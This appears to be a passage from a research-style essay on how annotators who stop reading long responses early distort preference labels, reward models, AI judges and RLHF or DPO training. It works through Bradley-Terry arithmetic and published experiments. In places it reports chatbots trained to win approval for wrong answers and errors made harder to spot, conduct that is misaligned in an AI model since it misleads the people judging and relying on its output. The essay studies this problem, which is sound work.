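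A logistic regression finds the chatbot strengths and the value of γ that best fit all the votes. It can separate the effect of strength from the effect of length because each chatbot's answers vary in length from question to question. The adjusted ranking uses only the strengths, so it predicts which chatbot would win if both answers had the same length.

In Huang and colleagues' second round of voting, γ for length was 0.39. If one chatbot beats another in 70 per cent of votes, and its answers are always three times as long, as in the example, its log-odds of winning are 0.85. Subtracting 0.39 for length leaves 0.46, which is a win rate of 61 per cent, so the chatbot is still ahead but by about half as much.

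The full method has similar terms for headings, lists and bold text. In the first round of RSI Arena, applying it turned a 21-point lead for NVIDIA's own chatbot over the best agent-trained one into a tie, on a scale where a 100-point lead means winning 64 per cent of votes. The individual values of γ are less reliable than that result suggests. Lists counted for more than length in the first round but less in the second, and the value for bold text fell from 0.22 to almost zero. As on Compar:IA, these features tend to occur together, so their effects are hard to separate by regression.

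Adjusting for length may also remove real differences in quality, because a longer answer can be more complete. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted the Compar:IA ranking for formatting, length and language, 36 of 116 chatbots moved by at least ten places. The ranking's correlation with an index of the chatbots' scores on other tests fell from 0.72 to 0.64. That drop could be chance, but there is no evidence that the adjustment improved the ranking.

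Removing the effect of length also can't give a reward model an ability to judge correctness that it never had. *One Bias After Another* includes a version of each reward model with the length signal removed. The AllenAI model's accuracy on wordy correct solutions rose from 56 to 76 per cent, so it evidently had some ability to recognise correct solutions, which the length signal had been masking. DeBERTa's accuracy fell to about 46 per cent whether the correct solution was wordy or concise, slightly worse than guessing.

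Human labels have the same limitation. Suppose Response 1 in the kettle example is three times as long as Response 2, and 80 per cent of annotators choose it because they never reach the bleach tip. The adjustment subtracts 0.39 from log-odds of 1.39, giving 73 per cent. If everyone had read the tip, perhaps 20 per cent would have chosen Response 1. The formula uses the number of words but not their content, so it would subtract the same amount if the last paragraph contained excellent advice. If the two responses were equally long, it would leave the 80 per cent unchanged.

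## What do the labels record when the ending went unread?

If most annotators stop before a serious error at the end of a response, their labels make the error look minor. In the example below, 30 per cent of annotators reach the error, and it lowers the response's score only 22 per cent as much as it would if everyone reached it. Hiring more annotators with the same reading habits doesn't fix this. High agreement among annotators doesn't rule out the problem either, because people who stop at the same point tend to make the same choice.

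### A serious error that few annotators reach

Suppose two responses are equally good except that one has a serious error in its last paragraph. Annotators who reach the error choose that response 10 per cent of the time. Those who stop earlier see nothing to separate the two and choose it 50 per cent of the time. If a share r of annotators reach the error, the share who choose the flawed response is

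P = 0.1 × r + 0.5 × (1 − r)

If 30 per cent reach it, P is 0.03 + 0.35, or 38 per cent.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two responses' scores is the log-odds of choosing one over the other. If every annotator reached the error, the flawed response would score ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 below the other. If 30 per cent reached it, the gap would be ln(0.62/0.38) = 0.49.

| Share who reach the error | Share who choose the flawed response | Loss of score | Share of the full loss |
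|---|---|---|---|
| 0 per cent | 50 per cent | 0 | 0 per cent |
| 30 per cent | 38 per cent | 0.49 | 22 per cent |
| 60 per cent | 26 per cent | 1.05 | 48 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 14 per cent | 1.82 | 83 per cent |
| 100 per cent | 10 per cent | 2.20 | 100 per cent |

The error lowers the score less than in proportion to the share of annotators who reach it, because log-odds change slowly near 50 per cent and quickly near 0. About five in eight annotators (62.5 per cent) would have to reach the error for it to lower the score by half as much as it should.

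Other features can outweigh a loss of 0.49. In the second round of voting in RSI Arena, a length advantage of one standard deviation added 0.39. That would offset four-fifths of the 0.49 lost when 30 per cent of annotators reach the error, but less than a fifth of the full loss of 2.20.

The labels also don't show why the loss is small. Annotators might choose a response 38 per cent of the time because 30 per cent of them read a serious error, or because all of them read a trivial one. The reward model receives the same labels in both cases. It may still learn that the error is serious from other pairs where similar errors come early and most annotators see them.

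### More annotators

The share of annotators who choose the flawed response would usually fall between 28 and 48 per cent with 100 annotators, and between 37 and 39 per cent with 10,000. Adding annotators makes the estimate more precise, but it stays centred on 38 per cent instead of moving towards 10.

Many developers merge several annotators' choices into one label. The table shows how often a majority vote would pick the flawed response if 30 per cent of annotators read far enough to reach the error. In the last column, the flawed response has the better opening, as in the kettle pair, so annotators who stop early choose it 80 per cent of the time.

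| Annotators per pair | Openings equally good | Flawed response has the better opening |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 per cent | 59 per cent |
| 3 | 32 per cent | 63 per cent |
| 5 | 28 per cent | 67 per cent |
| 25 | 11 per cent | 82 per cent |

When the openings are equally good, a larger panel is more likely to pick the right response. But a panel of 25 would penalise a response just as heavily for a trivial flaw if everyone read the flaw and 38 per cent still chose that response. When the flawed response has the better opening, a larger panel is more likely to get the label wrong, unless at least 43 per cent of annotators reach the error.

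Averaging people's judgements cancels mistakes that go in both directions, but not a mistake that most people share. Research on fact-checking has found both patterns. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a thesis on misinformation, reports that combining non-experts' judgements improved their quality. But in *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?* (2021), which used statements about COVID-19, workers in three of four batches rated statements as too true more often than too false.

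A developer who knew how many annotators had reached the error could try to correct for the rest. In the first example, the share of readers who chose the flawed response is

(0.38 − 0.5 × 0.7) / 0.3 = 0.10

Dividing by 0.3 also multiplies the random error by more than three. With 100 annotators, the corrected figure would have a margin of about 32 percentage points either way, too wide to be useful. If the developer knew which 30 people had reached the error and used only their labels, the margin would be about 11 points. A record of each annotator's scrolling is therefore much more useful than an estimate of how many people finish. However, people who finish may also differ from the rest in their tastes.

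### Agreement among people who stop early

Employers often treat agreement between annotators as a sign of good work. In the next table, the flawed response is still assumed to have the better opening, and annotators are right if they choose the other response.

| Share who reach the error | Right choices | Chance that two annotators agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 per cent | 20 per cent | 68 per cent |
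| 30 per cent | 41 per cent | 52 per cent |
| 60 per cent | 62 per cent | 53 per cent |
| 100 per cent | 90 per cent | 82 per cent |

If no annotators reach the error, they agree 68 per cent of the time and are usually wrong. If 30 per cent of them read to the end, accuracy doubles but agreement falls to 52 per cent. An employer who saw only the agreement figures might think the work had got worse. Agreement was also a poor guide to how much annotators read in PreferRead, where coverage was almost the same among those who agreed and those who disagreed.

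### How often do people miss errors?

To measure accuracy, a researcher needs responses whose errors someone has already verified. Hosking and colleagues found a gap between the factual errors crowd workers reported and those the researchers found themselves. The table gives the figures.

| Hidden instruction to the chatbot | Crowd workers found errors in | Researchers found errors in |
|---|---|---|
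| None | 4.3 per cent of responses | 20.3 per cent |
| Answer cautiously | 7.1 per cent | 12.5 per cent |
| Answer assertively | 2.2 per cent | 24.6 per cent |

Even if every error the workers reported was real, they found only about a fifth of the errors in ordinary responses and a tenth of those in assertive ones. These estimates are rough because the researchers checked only a sample of the responses and published overall rates rather than item-by-item comparisons.

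In an earlier experiment by the same team, workers agreed fairly well about factual errors, scoring 0.64 where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. People can easily agree about errors when most of them tick "no" most of the time.

Merging the workers' answers probably hid some of the errors they found. In the earlier experiment, the researchers took the most common answer among four workers and counted a tie as half an error. If the later experiment did the same, a worker who found an error would often have been outvoted. For example, if each worker had a 30 per cent chance of noticing an error, the merged data would record only about 22 per cent of errors.

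It is unclear how many of these errors the workers never read. They earned £0.60 per pair checked, and their median pay was more than £13 an hour, so the median time per pair was less than 2.8 minutes. In that time they had to read the prompt and both responses, answer a list of questions about each response and look up doubtful facts online. Many may have read a false statement without looking it up.

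Workers were more likely to report factual errors and contradictions in a response that answered the wrong question, although going off topic doesn't make a statement false. Hosking and colleagues suspect that workers formed an overall opinion early and let it influence their answers to the separate questions. An annotator who does this could fill in a detailed form about a response after reading only its opening.

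People can do much better when they have the time and training to read everything. In *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (2024), 14 academics and graduate students practised first, then spent about six minutes on each case in a task that required reading the whole text. In a check on 210 cases, annotators scored 95.7 out of 100 on F1, which falls when people miss errors or report false ones. Experts of the same kind supplied the correct answers, so the score is partly another measure of agreement. The researchers also chose tasks with objective answers, which many preference pairs don't have.

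Employers can also use gold questions to monitor accuracy during the work. For *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2021), the researchers tested workers on summaries whose factual accuracy was already known, and replaced all the answers of any worker who did too badly.

None of these results shows whether people miss late errors more often than early ones. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) tests errors at different positions in long responses, but on a reward model and an AI judge instead of people. Gardiner's essay markers penalised late errors less, but he didn't ask them to list the errors they had seen. An experimenter who moved the bleach tip between the start and end of Response 1 could also ask annotators, after their choice, to mark any errors they had noticed. (Training on the resulting labels might also make a chatbot's errors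 harder to spot, which is a separate problem.)

### People who change their minds

Some labels may not record a settled preference even if the annotator read every word. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such labels in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses. They found 44 cases where the same person gave identical responses from the same chatbot scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

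The researchers judged that the person had no real preference in 25 of the 44 cases and had made up a judgement on the spot in another 14. They attributed one case to a real but unsettled opinion and the other four to confusion or careless reading. In one of those four, the chatbot had only repeated the prompt, and the same person scored the reply 1 on one occasion and 47 on another.

The count for careless reading, four out of 44, may be too low. Ghafouri and colleagues classified the cases largely by the conversation's topic. They put all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges in the "no real preference" group, but someone who clicked without reading could have produced the same scores. They also looked only at inconsistent cases, so the figures don't show how common any of these problems is among all labels.

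The paper's main figures come from a second dataset. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, had 100 people from Prolific each rate the same 150 prompts from 0 (harmless) to 100 (extremely harmful). Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts by topic and calculated, for each person and topic,

inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within the topic / variance expected in a random group of their ratings

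According to the paper's abstract, filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict for 18.6 per cent of prompts and shifts average ratings by more than 13 points. The detailed results suggest smaller effects. The 13 points are the gap between the more consistent half of annotators, who gave higher harm ratings, and the less consistent half, so removing the less consistent half would raise the average by only about 6.6 points.

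The researchers simulated verdicts from panels of five people. The majority verdict changed for 17 prompts (11 per cent) when they drew the panels only from the consistent half, and for 11 prompts (7 per cent) when they drew them only from the inconsistent half. Those add up to 28 of the 150 prompts, or 18.7 per cent, so the published 18.6 per cent may combine two opposite kinds of filtering. Li and colleagues had deliberately chosen many borderline prompts, on which a few votes can change the result.

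These results are evidence that it matters whose ratings a developer keeps, but they aren't evidence about unread endings, because the annotators rated prompts, not responses, and the examples in the paper are only a sentence or two long. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention can't fully explain the inconsistency, because people who passed attention checks were inconsistent too. That is reasonable for short prompts, but passing an attention check doesn't show that someone would finish a 1,500-word response.

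The measure of inconsistency could even favour people who skim. Someone who notices only the topic and gives every prompt about privacy a 90 has an inconsistency of zero. Someone who reads closely might give 20 to a question about how schools store grades and 95 to a request for a particular child's records, which raises their inconsistency. A developer who filtered annotators by this measure might remove some of the most careful readers.

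### Does a fast choice mean an easy pair?

People tend to choose faster when they have a strong preference, so response time might show how strong each preference is at no extra cost. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) tried to use this to train better reward models.

Their method compares times only within groups of similar pairs, such as pairs of about the same length that one annotator judged. Suppose an annotator judged one pair quickly and another slowly. Let s₁ be the chosen response's lead in score in the quick pair, and s₂ its lead in the slow one. Training then tries to maximise

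[exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + 1)] × [exp(s₂) / (exp(s₂) + 1)]

This trains the reward model to score the chosen response higher in both pairs, and by a larger margin in the quick one. When the group has only one pair, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 preference pairs with four annotators each. Besides response time, they tried ranking pairs by how much the four annotators agreed, by how strong the annotators said their preferences were, or at random. The scores are from RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models.

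| Ranking of pairs by strength | Score |
|---|---|
| Agreement among annotators | 55.6 |
| Strength stated by the annotator | 53.2 |
| No ranking (Bradley-Terry model) | 52.6 |
| Random | 47.7 |
| Response time | 47.2 |

Ranking by response time worked no better than ranking at random, and clearly worse than ignoring time. Response time correlated only very weakly with agreement, which the researchers used as a stand-in for the true strength of preference (−0.05 overall and typically −0.08 within one annotator's work). This may be partly because the recorded times included the time annotators spent answering other questions and justifying their choices.

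Time was much more closely related to text length, with a median correlation of 0.47 within annotators, but the correlation doesn't show whether people read all the extra words in longer responses. At 238 words a minute, another 100 words should add about 25 seconds, and a much smaller increase would suggest skimming. Kaufmann and colleagues say annotators may skim or skip parts of longer texts. They removed every pair containing a text of more than 1,024 tokens (roughly 750 words), so the experiment leaves out the responses that people are most likely to stop reading partway through.

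The kettle pair shows how treating a fast choice as a strong preference could backfire. An annotator who stops after the five clear steps might choose Response 1 within a minute. Another might reach the bleach tip, look up whether it is dangerous and choose Response 2 after four minutes. If their other choices took about two minutes each, the method would treat the first annotator's mistake as a strong preference and the second annotator's correct choice as a weak one. Similarly, Kaufmann and colleagues suggest as one explanation for their results that consistently fast annotators may give poor labels that the method then treats as strong preferences.

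Ranking by agreement improved the reward model. This doesn't contradict the earlier warning about agreement, because agreement can be useful on most pairs and still mislead on those where every annotator misses the same late error. On such pairs, this method would teach the reward model to favour the flawed response even more strongly.

A quick choice may mean that the pair was easy or that the annotator didn't finish reading, and steady preferences like those of the fastest annotator in the story study don't show which. A developer could find out more by giving a sample of the quickly judged pairs to other annotators who have to read to the end. If they reversed very few of the choices, most of those pairs were probably easy. The developer should expect more reversals among slow choices, because they include more close calls, on which people often disagree even after reading everything.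 Even if the second group reversed quick choices only as often as slow ones, that would suggest that some of the first annotators had chosen too soon.

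## Do reward models and AI judges weigh the opening more than the ending?

Some reward models and AI judges weigh the opening more in some tests, but there is no consistent pattern. Reward models trained on only the first half of each response score about as well on a standard benchmark as models trained on whole responses. This could be because endings matter little, but there are several other possible explanations. Other experiments placed the same flaw early or late in a response. In one, AI judges reacted more strongly to the early flaw, and in another, a reward model caught late errors more reliably. None of these experiments used labels from annotators whose reading had been tracked, so they can't show whether reward models learn a bias from annotators' skimming.

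### What a reward model learns from enough labels

Training pushes a reward model to predict which response annotators choose, whether or not they choose well. Suppose a share p of annotators pick Response 1 in the kettle pair, and the reward model gives that choice a probability P. The average penalty is

−p ln P − (1 − p) ln(1 − P)

which is smallest when P equals p. If 80 per cent choose Response 1 because they never reach the bleach tip, the best prediction is 80 per cent, which puts the score of Response 1 ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 above that of Response 2. The average penalty is then 0.50. A model that recognised the danger and gave Response 1 a 20 per cent chance would have a penalty of 1.33, and training would push it back towards the annotators' mistake.

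With unlimited labels and a flexible enough model, the same holds for every kind of pair, except where preferences are circular (such as A over B, B over C and C over A), because no single set of scores can represent them. The reward model would then match the annotators' judgements and penalise late errors as lightly as they do.

Real reward models have limited data and must generalise, which can make them better than their annotators. In the earlier example, where 30 per cent of annotators reach a late error, the labels support a penalty of only 0.49, compared with 2.20 for an error everyone reads. Suppose a reward model detects the error but does not account for its position, and half of the errors in its training data come early. Annotators choose the flawed response 10 per cent of the time when the error is early and 38 per cent when it is late, or 24 per cent on average. The model therefore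 learns a single penalty of ln(0.76/0.24) = 1.15. If nine in ten errors come early, the penalty is 1.92. This model would penalise the bleach tip more than the annotators did, because it learned the penalty partly from responses where the error came early and they read it. With more data, the model could learn to penalise late errors less, which would remove this advantage.

Limited data can also make a reward model worse than its annotators. If the response with the better opening wins 90 per cent of pairs, a model can predict those labels from openings alone. Detecting bad endings would help only with the other 10 per cent, and the model would have to learn to recognise many different mistakes. A reward model could therefore give endings little weight even if every annotator had read them.

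A reward model processes the whole text, but it may make little use of some parts. *Lost in the Context* (Dou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models often pay little attention to the prompt and ignore parts of it that matter for judging the response. Training the models to focus on those parts improved their predictions of human preferences. The study was about prompts, so it doesn't show that reward models also neglect the endings of responses.

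### Training on openings alone

Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, cut the responses in existing preference datasets to their first 50, 40, 33 or 25 per cent, left the labels unchanged, and trained reward models on the shortened responses. They started each reward model from a small Google model with about two billion parameters and tested it on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

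| Training data | Whole responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.85 | 75.88 | 76.35 | 70.00 | 69.92 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.91 | 73.27 | 71.94 | 70.18 | 63.55 |
| RLHFlow | 65.96 | 72.16 | 69.71 | 62.44 | 55.62 |
| SHP | 70.08 | 70.56 | 69.89 | 68.82 | 67.12 |

Reward models trained on only the first half of each response did about as well as those trained on whole responses, and with RLHFlow they did better. The RLHFlow gain came entirely from RewardBench's reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 59.8 to 83.7 per cent, while accuracy in the other three categories changed by no more than 2.5 points. The RLHFlow model trained on whole responses was only ten points better than guessing on reasoning, so something may have gone wrong in its training.

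Skywork's total accuracy barely changed with the first 40 per cent of each response, but accuracy rose from 70.4 to 81.0 per cent on reasoning and fell from 80.7 to 70.4 per cent on ordinary chat. The half-point rise in the published total depends on how the four categories are weighted, since their plain average would fall from 75.9 to 75.2 per cent. The drop on chat suggests that the rest of the response mattered there, although chat accuracy fell much less with RLHFlow and SHP and rose slightly with UltraFeedback.

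UltraFeedback also has separate ratings for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions, and Qi and colleagues trained reward models on each. Average accuracy was 88 per cent with either the whole response or the first half, 79.5 per cent with the first fifth and 70.5 per cent with the first tenth. Guessing gives 50 per cent, so the first tenth was enough for more than half of the improvement over guessing achieved with whole responses.

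DPO gave similar results. Qi and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on the Skywork pairs and had GPT-4o compare its responses with a standard set. The original model won 21.5 per cent of comparisons after an adjustment for length. This rose to 24.9 per cent with training on whole responses and 25.2 with first halves, but was 21.1 with first quarters. The difference between whole responses and halves is too small to mean much, since the benchmark has only 805 prompts.

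Qi and colleagues then compared another DPO-trained model with the version it started from. At each token, they measured how differently the two models predicted what came next. The difference was largest near the start of a response and shrank as the response went on. They also let the trained model write the opening and the starting model write the rest. For a given overall departure from the starting model, this earned higher scores from a reward model than blending the two models' predictions throughout. So did using the trained model only at tokens where the two models' predictions differed most. (What reward models do to a trained chatbot is a separate question.)

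### Other explanations for the truncation results

A reward model trained on openings could still judge the rest of a response. It could learn to penalise advice to mix bleach with vinegar when that advice appears in a first paragraph, and then penalise it in the last paragraph of a test response. It could also learn to favour longer responses, because cutting both responses by the same percentage doesn't change the ratio of their lengths.

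Openings can also predict endings. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, worked out what a flexible reward model would learn from unlimited shortened pairs with the original labels:

P(opening A scores as the winner over opening B) = P(whole response A wins, given the two openings)

Such a model predicts the winner from everything the openings reveal, including how the responses will probably continue.

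Suppose annotators read everything and give the first and second halves equal weight, and that quality follows a bell curve. If the quality of one half is unrelated to that of the other, the response with the better first half wins 75 per cent of the time. That rises to 83 per cent with a correlation of 0.5 between the halves, and to 90 per cent with a correlation of 0.8. A reward model could therefore predict annotators' preferences well from first halves alone, even when annotators give both halves equal weight.

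Some evidence suggests that openings shape what follows, at least when a language model writes the response. In *InCo-DPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had a weaker model complete responses that a stronger model had started. Fewer than ten tokens from the stronger model were enough to raise the reward model's score for the finished response.

Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, built each response block by block, generating several candidates for each block and keeping the one a reward model preferred. They got better results by generating more candidates for early blocks (for example, six, three, two and one) than by generating three for each, and the worst results by generating more for late blocks. This could happen even if the judge didn't favour openings, because a better first block can improve everything after it. They suggest the end might matter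 more when a story has a plot twist or a piece of code has a final return statement.

RewardBench may also favour reward models that score responses by their openings. If most of its pairs have a clear winner by the halfway point, a model that ignores endings will lose few points. Qi and colleagues could have checked this by removing the second half of each test response. They did something similar with the Skywork training pairs, using a DPO-trained model's implicit scores. Early text predicted many of the labels, but agreement kept rising as the scores covered more of each response, so the later text did contain useful information.

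### Who made the labels

Truncation results can reveal human skimming only if people made the labels. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, as Wang, Li and colleagues note, and it processed both responses in full. Reward models trained on half of each UltraFeedback response still did almost as well as those trained on the whole, and annotator fatigue can't explain that result.

Skywork and RLHFlow are harder to interpret because Qi and colleagues don't trace where the labels in either dataset came from, though they call the Skywork labels human-annotated at one point. They say that language models wrote the responses in all three datasets, and they suspect that this concentrated the differences between responses in the openings.

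They also tested that idea on SHP, a dataset of Reddit comments written by people and labeled by users' votes. The pattern was at least as strong there, with accuracy falling by only three points when the reward model was trained on the first quarter of each response. So the pattern isn't limited to AI-written text or AI-made labels. Reddit users may vote without finishing long comments, but nobody recorded how much they had read, and the pattern could also arise because a comment that starts badly probably continues badly.

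### Scores for unfinished responses

Another way to look for a bias towards openings is to have an existing reward model score part of a response, then compare that score with the one for the whole response. Wang, Li and colleagues did this with five responses to each of their prompts. Scores for the first 100 tokens correlated at 0.81 with scores for the complete responses, which seems to suggest that the remaining text had little effect on the scores.

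Part of this correlation is automatic, because when a response had fewer than 100 tokens, the "partial" and complete versions were identical and got the same score. Wang, Li and colleagues mention these short responses but don't say how many there were. If short responses made up a quarter of the sample, and their scores had the same average and spread as the others, the correlation among longer responses would be about 0.75. If they made up half, it would be 0.62. The researchers also combined responses to many prompts. Some prompts probably lead to high scores for almost any response, which would raise the correlation further without helping anyone choose between two responses to the same prompt.

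In *TreeBoN*, Qiu, Lu and colleagues (2024) scored the first third of each response and then the whole, with a maximum length of 192 tokens. Among responses to a single prompt, they found almost no correlation between the two scores. This doesn't contradict the 0.81 correlation, because they tested only one prompt and used a different reward model, but it shows that a high correlation across many prompts needn't hold within one.

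Qiu, Lu and colleagues also tracked the reward model's score sentence by sentence. In a response about estimating variance, the score fell by 6.1 at a sentence ending in "the following formula:" and then rose by 4.7 over the next two lines, which gave the formula and began to explain its symbols. The reward model may have scored each fragment as if it were a finished response. If so, the drop was reasonable, because a response that ends before giving the formula it promised is a bad one.

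Reward models are ordinarily trained only on whole responses, and Rashid and colleagues prove that a model trained this way can give unfinished responses any score at all. In their example, a model scores every unfinished response at zero and gives its real score only at the last token, yet its training penalty is no higher than that of a model with sensible scores throughout. Real reward models needn't behave like this, but the theorem is a reason not to treat their scores for unfinished responses as a measure of how much the opening counts.

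Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained reward models at Meta to give useful scores at every token. He added two terms to the usual penalty for each response:

0.01 × Σ (r_k − r_final)² + 0.1 × Σ (r_k − r_(k+1))²

Here r_k is the score after k tokens and r_final is the score for the whole response. The first term pulls each intermediate score towards the final one, and the second discourages sudden jumps. In each bracket, training holds the later score fixed and adjusts the earlier one. If half the responses with a particular opening get a final score of 3 and half get 1, the best score for that opening is 2.

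Standard reward models picked the better response between 48 and 60 per cent of the time when Nikulkov read their scores halfway through. With the extra terms, the largest model was right 88.9 per cent of the time at halfway and 93.6 per cent at the end. The first half therefore contained most of the information needed to pick the better response, but the intermediate scores didn't reflect it under standard training.

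Nikulkov also trained models on different datasets, which allows a rough comparison between human and AI labels. The last column shows how much of their final improvement over guessing the models had reached by the halfway point.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Accuracy at halfway | Accuracy at the end | Share of the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | People | 66.1 per cent | 72.5 per cent | 72 per cent |
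| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 76.1 per cent | 81.9 per cent | 82 per cent |
| Skywork | Unclear | 84.6 per cent | 92.1 per cent | 82 per cent |

The first half accounts for less of the improvement under human labels than under GPT-4's, whereas it should account for more if people often skipped endings. Random mistakes in the human labels don't easily explain this, because they would reduce the improvement at both points in about the same proportion. But the comparison is only weak evidence against an effect of skimming, since the datasets contain different responses. Anthropic's responses are also short, as the PreferRead pairs taken from them show, and skimming should have more effect on longer ones.

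### Moving a flaw

Changing the ending is a more direct test, and Nikulkov gives some small examples. For a question asking the capital of Italy, "Rome" got the highest score. Adding "GA", which turns the answer into a city in the American state of Georgia, lowered the score, as did adding "also known as The City of Love", which is wrong. But the score also fell, and only partly recovered, after the correct addition "also known as The Eternal City", so extra words may explain some of the drop for the wrong endings.

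He also asked for the first ten Fibonacci numbers. The score dropped sharply at a wrong number, then partly recovered as correct numbers followed. It also fell when the response continued to an eleventh number. These examples show that a reward model can react to the last few words, but the responses were at most one line long.

In one test, *Long-form RewardBench* planted a single factual or safety error at different positions in much longer responses and compared how well ordinary reward models and AI judges detected it. A reward model from Skywork caught errors more reliably when they were near the end. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, was worst at catching errors in the middle and got worse as responses became longer.

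The Skywork result is the opposite of what a bias towards openings would produce. One possible reason is that such models calculate their score at the last token, where recent text may have more influence. The model may also have learned to recognise factual and safety errors from text in many positions. But planted errors are probably easier to recognise than the bleach tip, which reads like ordinary household advice.

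AI judges showed the opposite tendency in a different test. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) showed judges short answers to factual questions, along with the reasoning that had led to each answer, and asked whether the answers were correct. The researchers inserted four true but irrelevant statements, such as the fact that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days, at either the start or the end of the reasoning. The table shows the percentage of answers that each judge accepted as correct.

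| Judge | Nothing inserted | Inserted at the start | Inserted at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.6 | 18.4 | 39.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24.4 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.0 | 61.0 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.4 | 58.0 | 81.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.0 | 74.8 | 88.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.2 | 92.8 | 95.4 |

All six judges accepted fewer answers when the statements came first. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell by 30 percentage points when the statements were at the start and by 9 when they were at the end. Tu and colleagues suggest that an early problem casts doubt on all the reasoning after it, while a late one leaves the earlier steps intact. Gardiner's essay markers may have reacted to early errors in a similar way.

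However, the inserted statements were true and had no bearing on whether the answer was right, so an ideal judge would have ignored them in both positions. When Tu and colleagues made all four statements false, GPT-4o accepted 23.4 per cent of answers with the statements at the start, slightly more than when they were true, so it seems to have reacted mainly to their irrelevance. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how judges treat a confused opening than of whether they would notice a dangerous ending. Tu and colleagues also had the judges answer immediately, and a judge that works through the text before deciding might be less sensitive to position.

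*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025) tested the effect of length, not position. Language models asked to criticise worked solutions got much worse at finding errors as the solutions got longer. Process reward models, which score each step of a solution separately, performed about the same at every length, but they could still perform poorly. One had an F1 score of only 22 per cent on calculation errors, compared with 36 per cent for DeepSeek-V3 used as a critic.

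When AI judges add labels to a human-labelled dataset, those labels can be affected if the judges overreact to clumsy openings or miss errors in the middle, even if the human annotators read every word. Most of the judges in these tests are well behind the best current models, so the effect sizes may be out of date.

### Swapping the endings

To test the human case directly, researchers would track annotators' reading as they compare long responses. They would randomly give half the annotators an ordinary screen and the other half a screen that ensures they read to the end. They would then train two reward models from the same starting model on the same pairs, one with each group's labels. They would need to repeat the training several times because runs can differ by chance.

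Next, they would score new responses with their endings swapped. The kettle pair gives two openings (the clear steps and the plain paragraph) and two endings (the bleach tip and the reminder to rinse), which make four responses. Suppose the reward model trained on labels from the ordinary screen gave these scores:

| | Ends with the reminder to rinse | Ends with the bleach tip |
|---|---|---|
| Opens with the clear steps | 2.5 | 2.0 |
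| Opens with the plain paragraph | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The effect of the opening is the average difference between the rows, (2.0 + 1.9)/2 = 1.95. The effect of the ending is the average difference between the columns, (0.5 + 0.4)/2 = 0.45. The larger effect of the opening isn't a bias in itself, since the clear steps might deserve it, so we need to compare the ending's effect on the two reward models. If changing the ending changed the other model's scores by 1.80, the model trained on labels from the ordinary screen would have learned only a quarter of the penalty learned from full reading.

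If both reward models penalised the bleach tip heavily, they would probably have learned about the danger from other responses, and the unread endings would have done little harm. If both penalised it lightly, they might not recognise the danger at all, or they might give endings little weight regardless of what annotators read. Moving the tip to the first paragraph would help to tell these explanations apart, because a model that doesn't recognise the danger would penalise the tip lightly there too.

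The swapped responses would have to read naturally. A reminder to rinse the kettle fits either opening, but many endings refer to something earlier in the response. Editors could smooth the transitions, as long as they edited the original responses to the same extent so that editing alone didn't change the scores. The screen could also distort the result, for example if comprehension questions drew extra attention to the last paragraph.

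The PreferRead data could support a pilot, but its 3,000 judgements are few for training a reward model, and its responses are all short. Labelling 10,000 pairs of 750-word responses, with one label from each group and seven minutes per label, would take about 2,300 hours and cost $35,000 at $15 an hour.

A cheaper first step would replace the annotators with an AI judge. The judge could label the dataset twice, once from whole responses and once from only the first 60 per cent of each. Researchers would then train a reward model on each set of labels, giving both models the full responses, and run the same swaps. This would show what a reward model learns when its labels are known not to depend on the endings, though real annotators skip different amounts of different responses.

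## What happens to a model trained on such rewards?

Training can turn a modest bias in the labels into a strong tendency in the chatbot, because it keeps favouring whatever scores well. The theory behind this is fairly clear, but no published experiment seems to show that partial reading by annotators makes the endings of responses worse. In the best-known related experiment, RLHF raised the share of a chatbot's wrong answers that people approved from 41 to 65 per cent, but a re-analysis found serious problems with how the chatbot was trained. Responses do often get less accurate towards the end, but there are other possible reasons, such as models running out of facts they can reproduce reliably.

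### How training widens a gap

Rearranging DPO's formula for a response's score, with β as its constant, shows how scores change what the chatbot writes:

new odds of A over B = old odds × exp((r_A − r_B) / β)

RLHF has the same ideal solution if it includes the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose a chatbot starts out equally likely to write either kettle response, and 80 per cent of annotators choose Response 1, giving it a 1.39-point lead, or odds of 4 to 1. If β is 1, the trained chatbot writes Response 1 80 per cent of the time. Halving β to 0.5 squares the odds to 16 to 1, or 94 per cent, and halving it again to 0.25 squares them to 256 to 1, or 99.6 per cent. This process is useful when the majority is right, because it turns a moderate preference for good responses into consistently good behaviour.

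Training may also improve some parts of a response at the expense of others. Suppose training can make ten units of improvement, divided between the opening and the ending, and x units raise a part's quality by √x, so the first few units help most. The opening and ending matter equally to the user, but the reward model gives the ending less weight. The table shows the division that earns the highest score from the reward model.

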